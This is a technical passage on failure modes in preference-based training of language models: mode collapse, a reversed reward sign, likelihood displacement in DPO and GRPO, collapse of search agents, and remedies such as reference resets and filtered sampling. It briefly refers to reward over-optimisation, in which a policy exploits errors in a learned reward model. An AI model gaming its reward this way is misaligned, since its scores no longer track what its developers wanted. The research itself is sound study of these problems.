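A policy with mode collapse gives only a few of the good answers available to it. The learned reward usually rises. Sample likelihood rises if the surviving answers are common under the reference model and falls if they are rare.

Judging answers one at a time can miss a loss of variety. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cite an earlier comparison in which RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning but produced much less varied text. They measure variety among answers to the same prompt separately from variety across prompts. A policy that gives one fixed answer per prompt would look varied in a log that mixes prompts, so a developer has to sample the same prompt several times to detect the problem.

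### A reversed reward sign

Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Training then minimised the reward, yet the text stayed fluent. Such a bug would usually produce incoherent text, but this one also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty must still have restrained the policy for the text to stay fluent, so the two reversals presumably cancelled there and training maximised

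−E_π[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)/λ). In the example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and λ = 1, training from the reference model lowers reward from 0.50 to 0.27 and sample likelihood from −1.04 to −1.20. This small joint fall comes from optimising the wrong objective perfectly. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reward falls from 0.70 to 0.26 but sample likelihood rises from −1.03 to −0.82, because the worst answer is also the most probable.

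### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO's loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

−ln σ(λ · [x(y⁺) − x(y⁻)]),

where x is the log ratio and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the log ratios matters. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.20, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. At λ = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.585, although the preferred answer is now half as likely. The missing 0.29 of probability goes to answers outside the pair.

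Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why some decline is normal. The average log ratio over the reference model's own samples is

E_ref[ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)] = Σ_y π_ref(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref‖π).

This average therefore cannot be positive. It is zero when training starts from the reference model, and any change to the policy makes it negative. In the example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, moving to the optimal policy lowers it to −0.12, even though the best answer becomes more likely.

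The identity applies to preferred answers only if they resemble samples from the reference model. The usual DPO recipe makes this roughly true by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. When Rafailov and colleagues did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, the log ratios of both preferred and rejected answers fell while the gap widened. Without the fine-tuning, the log ratios showed no clear trend, and those of preferred answers stayed above zero. The identity does not determine how far the probability falls or which answers gain the lost probability.

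Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
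|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but one from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. These shifts result from how the model represents tokens. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors.

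If the token vectors lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, the direction from "Never" to "No" also leads to "Yes". Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.1 for "Never", 0.8 for "No" and 0.1 for "Yes". Moving the hidden vector by 2 in that direction changes them to 0.002, 0.13 and 0.87. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now more likely than either.

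For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors of the two answers in a pair. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs that differed in this score. As predicted, the higher a set's score, the more the probability of preferred answers fell. Edit distance, a measure proposed earlier, barely predicted the size of the drop.

Training meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests instead lowered their refusal rates, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers did too, but it raised refusal rates less than the filtering did.

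Displacement isn't always harmful, however. Shi and colleagues trained a 7B and a 35B model with DPO and two related methods, and compared the probability of preferred answers with a reward model's estimate of how often the trained model would beat its competitors. The best results usually came at intermediate probabilities. A curve fitted the data with about 25% less error than a straight line, though part of that improvement comes from the curve's extra parameter. Higher probabilities went with better recall of facts, and lower ones with more varied text.

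### Newer findings on DPO

Displacement probably does more harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct and probability lost from a correct answer is likely to move to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO degraded mathematics and reasoning. It also notes that researchers still measure the similarity of answer pairs in different ways.

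*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) traces part of the problem to the divergence penalty. Many divergences have the form E_ref[f(π(y)/π_ref(y))], and the paper proves that resisting displacement requires a function f whose minimum is at 1 or above. The usual function for KL, f(t) = t · ln t, fails this condition because its minimum is at 1/e, or about 0.37. Meeting the condition may not be sufficient. A new loss designed around the condition reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks, though most tests used one model and one dataset.

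Some recent reports use "displacement" more loosely. *ACPO* (2026) describes it in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred answers (λ times the log ratio) rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. At +2, preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues' definition compares probability with its value at the start of training, and the preferred answers had lost probability only since the peak.

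Discarding similar pairs may also waste useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them with a curriculum. On Llama-3-8B, this approach beat two modified DPO losses designed to prevent displacement.

All these studies track the policy's probability for fixed answers. They do not establish a joint fall, because a displaced policy may generate text that is more or less likely under the reference model than before.

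### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO gives wrong answers negative weights, so it can have a similar effect. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, they sampled eight answers and kept the problem only if some were right and some wrong. They then made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model before the next problem.

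For some problems, the correct answers became less likely or only slightly more likely. The term "lazy likelihood displacement" covers both outcomes. Setting the negative weights to zero made the gains several times larger on many problems, though on one model some gains shrank.

The affected problems tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one case, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 at a later step and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token in that answer equally, including the steps it shares with correct answers.

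Deng and colleagues therefore score each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it would hurt the correct answers, and reduce the penalty on the worst offenders. The average scores over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
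| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These gains are modest and uneven. Nearly all the 3B model's improvement came from the AMC and AIME contests, and its scores on two other benchmarks fell. Removing all negative weights lowered the Math model's average to 39.8, so penalties on wrong answers are useful overall. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also recommends treating individual tokens differently instead of ignoring wrong answers.

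These experiments measured the policy's probability for its own correct answers after one update, not the reference model's probability for new text, so they do not show a joint fall.

### The collapse of search agents

The effect is more serious in long runs with tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the KL coefficient was 0.001. Reward dropped to zero within 300 steps in all four ordinary GRPO runs.

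One 3B run illustrates the sequence:

- Early on, reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat.
- From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood declined slowly. Reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
- After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and reward began to fall. Entropy also surged, although responses did not get much longer.

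Shared search queries seem to be one cause. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response's search. In one pair, both searches were good, but one response answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other only "North Queensland". GRPO penalised the whole second response, including its search.

The proposed fix, LLDS, penalises updates that lower the probability of responses with zero or positive weights. It applies to a search or an answer only if its total log-probability has fallen, and then only to the tokens responsible. At a strength of 0.01 it delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while at 0.2 training remained stable. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks:

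| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

A variant with a lighter penalty on final answers raised the 3B base model's score to 0.440, because the model began to search more than once. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints before collapse. PPO was more stable and reached 0.431 with the 7B base model, so much of the gain with that model probably comes from avoiding the collapse.

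Falling likelihood and rising entropy are partly the same measurement, because the average log-probability that a policy gives to its own fresh samples is exactly −H(π). Seeing them together is therefore limited evidence for Deng and colleagues' view that falling likelihood causes the entropy surge. The success of LLDS is better evidence that preserving the likelihood of correct responses matters.

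They did not report sample likelihood, but the entropy curve gives an upper bound on it. Sample likelihood cannot exceed −H(π), and it equals −H(π) when the policy matches the reference model. If training starts there and entropy later exceeds its initial value, sample likelihood must have fallen by at least as much as entropy rose. These runs sampled from the full distribution and response length barely changed, so the surge in token entropy implies a fall in sample likelihood. Reward ended at zero, so the final collapse was almost certainly a joint fall relative to the start, provided the initial reward was above zero. The slow decline before step 120 was not a joint fall, because reward was still rising.

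### What to log

In the search run, the likelihood of correct responses started to decline about 60 steps before reward did, so reward alone is a late warning. Shi and colleagues found two other warning signs in DPO-type training: the entropy among the ten most probable tokens starts to fall after rising, and those tokens' combined probability drops.

The following comparisons would separate the failures in a real run:

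- **Learned reward and sample likelihood.** If both fall, as measured by a frozen reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, the run has a joint fall.
- **Raw reward and the number being maximised.** With a reversed sign, the reward model's own scores fall while the optimiser's objective improves.
- **Learned reward and an independent judge.** Over-optimisation raises the first and eventually lowers the second. A few enormous scores in a batch, with little change in divergence, would suggest heavy-tailed errors.
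- **Several answers to the same prompt.** Near-identical answers indicate mode collapse, even if each one is good.
- **The policy's probability for a fixed set of good answers.** A decline while the reward or the preference margin improves indicates displacement. The set has to stay fixed, because the likelihood of fresh samples also changes with entropy.

Sample likelihood, entropy and KL divergence should add up to zero when measured as totals over whole responses. This is a real check only if the code computes entropy from the full distribution at each token. If it uses only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities, the sum is zero by construction. A persistent gap suggests altered sampling or a mixture of per-token averages and totals.

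## Remedies matched to causes

A remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, a stronger KL penalty restrains a policy that is drifting toward gibberish. But it lowers reward if the policy is already more peaked than the optimum, and it makes collapse easier to reach if the code puts the k3 estimator in the reward.

### Training only on selected samples

When negative weights on borrowed samples cause the fall, the simplest remedy is to remove them. Suppose the samples come from the reference model, the update has no importance ratio, and every weight w(y) is zero or positive. Training then maximises

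Σ_y π_ref(y) · w(y) · ln π(y).

This is the usual loss for imitating a dataset in which each response appears in proportion to π_ref(y) · w(y). The best policy copies those proportions:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · w(y) / E_ref[w]

When the model has a separate logit for each response, training reaches this policy from any starting point. That may be why reward and likelihood both rose in Lee and Lim's dropout runs, even when training started from random parameters.

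In the four-response example, adding 1 to each reward leaves only D with a negative weight. Setting that weight to zero gives:

| Response | π_ref | Weight | π after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Training raises reward from 0.52 to 0.67 and sample likelihood from −1.28 to −1.16, but lowers entropy from 1.28 to 0.92. The loss of entropy outweighs both gains, so the original objective, J, falls from 0.52 to 0.43.

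The same formula shows when selection raises both averages. For any quantity g,

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w].

If the weight w equals r + ln π_ref plus a constant and is never negative, average reward and sample likelihood both rise when the covariance condition for λ = 1 holds over the reference model's responses. Selecting by reward alone always raises reward, but it raises likelihood only if reward and log-probability have a positive covariance. In the example, using the original rewards as weights raises reward to 0.75 but lowers sample likelihood slightly, to −1.31.

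Reward dropout is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers generate several responses to each prompt and fine-tune on the best ones. If a checker gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, training ends with the reference model restricted to correct answers.

However, keeping the top quantile of samples, as Lee and Lim do, does not guarantee positive weights. In the example with the original rewards, the top quarter is B alone, with a weight of −0.30, so training makes the best response less likely. A threshold above zero would guarantee positive weights, but it would discard all four responses and nearly every long text. Giving each sample that is kept a weight of 1 avoids both problems.

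### How much the rejected samples are worth

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this kind of filtering with full policy gradients on mathematics problems. Their basic method, RAFT, samples four answers per problem from the current policy and trains only on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds a clipped importance ratio. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, after tuning each method separately:

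| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Xiong and colleagues found a surprisingly small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO, which the way baselines work helps explain. A reward of 1 or −1 is twice a reward of 1 or 0, minus 1, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average on-policy update. With perfectly fresh samples, training on correct answers alone therefore has the same average update as REINFORCE on correct and incorrect answers, apart from a factor of two. Xiong and colleagues resampled often enough to be nearly on-policy. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, which reused a fixed set of samples, discarding the incorrect ones reduced accuracy much more.

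The main side effect was a rapid loss of entropy. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy steadier and improved the later results. RAFT with the importance sampling ratio but no clipping did worse than RAFT with neither.

Xiong and colleagues also tested which wrong answers do the most harm. Dropping problems where all four answers were wrong gave REINFORCE its largest gain, while dropping problems where all four were right did little. Dropping both kinds matched GRPO, at 56.4 and 28.5. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mostly from ignoring these problems. That is probably not the whole explanation. Subtracting each problem's mean reward also gives these problems zero weight, but the variant that did only this did not improve reward.

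### Starting from the reference model

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, optimizing the exact objective won't push the learned reward below its initial value. Starting this way has little downside when the reference is a good model. Negative weights, a biased KL gradient or an entropy bonus can still move the policy away from a good starting point.

Lee and Lim's comparison of random and pretrained starts is the only direct test. The pretrained start made reward and likelihood fall together less often, but probably for a reason other than blocking the exact objective, such as the text being fluent from the start.

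### Resetting the reference during training

A reference reset returns the divergence to zero, and the guarantee about reward applies again from that point. A policy that has become too peaked relative to its original reference therefore no longer has to give up reward to reduce the penalty.

Resets also let a policy move far from its starting point under a strong penalty. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, each round of exact optimization adds 1/λ to the log-odds of success. At λ = 1, a policy that starts with a 10% success rate would reach 94% after five rounds, but would stop at 23% without resets.

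*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy-gradient training can make the best response exponentially rare while reward rises, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. This failure, which the paper calls coverage collapse, is a reason to prefer many strongly penalised rounds to one weakly penalised run.

In a simple case of how this starts, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1, and a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6. The other 0.3 is spread thinly over many worthless responses. With one logit per response and no penalty, the average update is +0.156 for the good response's logit but only +0.036 for the best one's, because updates scale with probability. After normalisation, the best response has lost probability even though the average reward has risen.

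A fixed penalty does not solve this. The policy can get near the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty lets the best response become very rare first. Resetting the reference each round allows the policy to stay close to the current reference. If every round is solved exactly, the gap to the maximum reward after t rounds is at most λ · ln C / t, where C is the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce a best response. For C = 6 and λ = 1, the gap is below 0.1 after 18 rounds. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for complete algorithms assume a model with fixed features and rewards that are linear in those features, a setting very different from full training of a language model.

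The experimental results are mixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares GRPO with and without resets on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. A gold reward model judged the summaries and GPT-4.1-Nano the instructions. The percentages of wins against reference responses were:

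| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets helped three of the four summarisation models a lot but hardly helped with instruction following. They also need more computation. Longer rounds tended to work better, but most of these experiments used 200 steps per round because 400 took too much computation.

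Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used resets to prolong the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. Near the end of the first of eight runs, validation scores became unstable, and continuing the run caused programming scores to drop sharply. The researchers reset the reference model and the optimiser's state, then resumed with the same settings, and scores improved again. By the end of the eighth run, average accuracy had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming.

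This is weak evidence about the effect of the reference policy. The optimiser reset could have helped on its own, and later resets coincided with new data, altered rewards or more samples per problem. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the exact optimum would have allowed very large changes from the reference without any reset. *Scaling Up RL* attributes the stalling to a KL term that increasingly dominated the loss. With such a small coefficient, such dominance would more likely come from extreme values of the k3 estimator on a few tokens than from the true divergence.

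Resetting the reference model carries two risks. If the policy has already deteriorated, the penalty starts to preserve the damage, so the new reference should be a checkpoint from before the drop. The logged sample likelihood also jumps if the code starts computing it with the new reference. In the three-response example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, a reset at the optimum raises the logged value from −0.880 to −0.769 even though the policy hasn't changed. When monitoring for a joint fall, likelihoods from before and after a reset are comparable only if the code computes both with a frozen copy of the original model.

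### Controlling the strength of the penalty

An adaptive λ is a poor remedy when reward and likelihood fall together, because raising λ can cause both to fall. A developer who sees this happen as λ rises can hold λ constant, cap it or only let it decrease, though a lower λ gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward model.

The paper on gradient regularisation tested a decreasing coefficient schedule with Pythia 1B. In round i, the coefficient was λ/i and the reference stayed fixed, which makes the exact optimum the same as after i rounds with reference resets. The schedule beat a constant coefficient but did not match resets, so the path to the optimum seems to matter as well as the optimum itself.

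Another approach controls the reward instead of the divergence. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) addresses objectives that combine several reward models. Each model is useful only up to a certain score, which depends partly on how strongly the models correlate. The method turns these scores into constraints and uses Lagrange multipliers to learn each model's weight during training.

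*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The method first uses a trial run without a KL penalty to find the learned reward at which a gold model's score peaks. The main run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while reaching that reward. If m is the multiplier on the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(m · r(y)), so the method amounts to choosing the KL coefficient λ = 1/m automatically.

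Training toward a target reward can deliberately lower reward and likelihood together. Suppose the target in the three-response example is 0.7, which corresponds to λ = 1.18. A policy that answers A 98% of the time has overshot the target. Bringing it back lowers its reward from 0.98 to 0.70 and its sample likelihood from −0.71 to −0.90. This may well be an improvement if the reward model is unreliable above 0.7. The drawback is that someone has to find the target, although Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a way to search for it during a single run.

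### Two penalties in one supervised loss

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) penalises divergence from both a fixed reference, the initial model π_0, and a moving one, the latest policy π_t, with weights ρ and 1 − ρ respectively. Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty for diverging from a blend of the two models, proportional to π_0^ρ · π_t^(1−ρ).

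Their algorithm, DAR, does not follow the policy gradient of this objective. It samples responses from π_t and fine-tunes on them with the weight

(π_0(y)/π_t(y))^ρ · exp(A(y)/λ),

where A(y) is the response's reward minus the average for its prompt, rescaled across the batch. The weight is always positive, so no sample can push the policy away from itself without limit.

The combined penalty is weaker than it looks. Leaving out the rescaling, a policy that stops changing must satisfy

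π(y)^ρ ∝ π_0(y)^ρ · exp(r(y)/λ),

which makes it the ordinary optimum for a coefficient of ρλ. At λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, values from the paper's ablations, the effective coefficient is 0.005. The moving reference slows the approach to this optimum but does not change it.

DAR is also closer to rejection sampling than it appears from its formula. He et al. cap each weight and found that a cap of 20 worked best. If λ = 0.05 and the first factor in the weight is near 1, a response reaches that cap at a rescaled advantage of only 0.15, while a response at −0.15 has a weight of 0.05. Most above-average responses therefore get the same weight, and most others get almost none.

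In tests with Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR's answers beat those of the initial model 92.4% of the time on average, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Nearly all the advantage over GRPO came from summarisation and helpfulness, since the two methods were almost level on harmlessness, at 85.8% and 85.5%. In a separate test on general instructions, DAR also outscored repeated fine-tuning on the best of several samples, by 8.54 to 8.38 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked out of ten.

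A more relevant comparison kept both penalties but replaced the supervised loss with ordinary policy gradients. Reward collapsed in that version, whereas DAR trained steadily. This supports the view that positive weights prevent some collapses, although the curves show reward, not sample likelihood. Without the fixed reference (ρ = 0), the model trained with DAR produced needlessly long responses, and 8% of them had no end token. DAR also needs fresh samples from the current policy, so it cannot fix a run that depends on old data.

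### Mixing in pretraining text

An older remedy adds ordinary text to the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its version PPO-ptx. The objective becomes

J(π) + γ · E_D[ln π(x)],

where D is the pretraining data and γ sets the strength of the new term. OpenAI added it because RLHF had made the models worse at public language benchmarks. It made little difference to how much people liked the responses.

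The term that PPO-ptx adds protects the policy's probability for existing human text, which is different from sample likelihood. In the example with 50,000 tokens, moving 1% of the policy's probability to poor tokens lowers sample likelihood by 0.164 per token. The log-probability of a sensible human-written token drops by only about 0.010, no matter how bad the poor tokens are. PPO-ptx would therefore do little to prevent the drift. It may help indirectly, because the same parameters determine how the model writes in general, but that is a guess.

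### Sampling at a lower temperature

A developer who only wants higher reward and likelihood from a finished policy may not need more training. Lowering the sampling temperature raises both if the policy is near its optimum and the covariance condition holds as the distribution sharpens. In the three-response example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the optimal policy's reward from 0.731 to 0.937 and its sample likelihood from −0.880 to −0.737, while entropy drops from 0.77 to 0.28. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the condition fails, so the same change raises reward from 1.35 to 1.62 but lowers sample likelihood from −1.33 to −1.45.

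These figures apply the temperature to whole responses. Software applies it token by token, which is only roughly equivalent. Lowering the temperature also cannot fix a broken policy. If a bad response has a probability of 0.6 and four good ones have 0.1 each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the bad one's probability to 0.9.

Lowering the temperature during training is riskier because it reduces exploration and, unless the code accounts for it, distorts the KL estimate. In an early-stage test in *Scaling Up RL*, average reward and contest scores deteriorated at a sampling temperature of 0.6 but improved steadily at 1.2.

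### The evidence for each remedy

Lee and Lim's two remedies, reward dropout and starting from a pretrained model, are the only ones here with published plots of both reward and sample likelihood. The others are supported by tests of reward or accuracy, or by the algebra of the objective.

| Cause or problem | Remedy | Tested against a joint fall? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative weights on borrowed samples | Keep only positive weights | Yes, by Lee and Lim, but their runs also changed the entropy term | Less variety |
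| Negative weights on borrowed samples | Taper them or lower the baseline | Inferred; tests showed steadier accuracy | Weaker correction of mistakes |
| Start more peaked than the optimum | Start from the reference model | Partly; pretrained starts made joint falls rarer for Lee and Lim, probably for another reason | None, but other causes remain |
| Policy too peaked for its reference | Reset the reference | Inferred; gains in quality were mixed | Looser tie to the original model |
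| λ rising during the run | Fix, cap or lower λ | Inferred from the objective | Less control over divergence |
| Reward beyond its useful range | Constrained RLHF | No; it can cause a joint fall on purpose | Needs a target reward |
| Mismeasured KL penalty | Sample from the full distribution; put k1 in the reward | Inferred; tests showed stable training | Often a noisier estimate than k3 |
| Entropy bonus without a reference | Use a KL penalty | Inferred; most penalised runs stayed stable | Slower change |
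| GRPO penalties on good steps | Protect the likelihood of correct responses | Partly; it prevented a collapse that was almost certainly a joint fall | Can hold back useful changes |
| Unstable policy-gradient updates | Weighted supervised training with two penalties | Inferred; He and colleagues avoided a reward collapse | Needs fresh samples |
| Lost skill on ordinary text | Mix in pretraining data | No; it protects a different quantity | Extra computation |
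| Finished policy too random | Sample at a lower temperature | Inferred from the covariance condition | Less variety |
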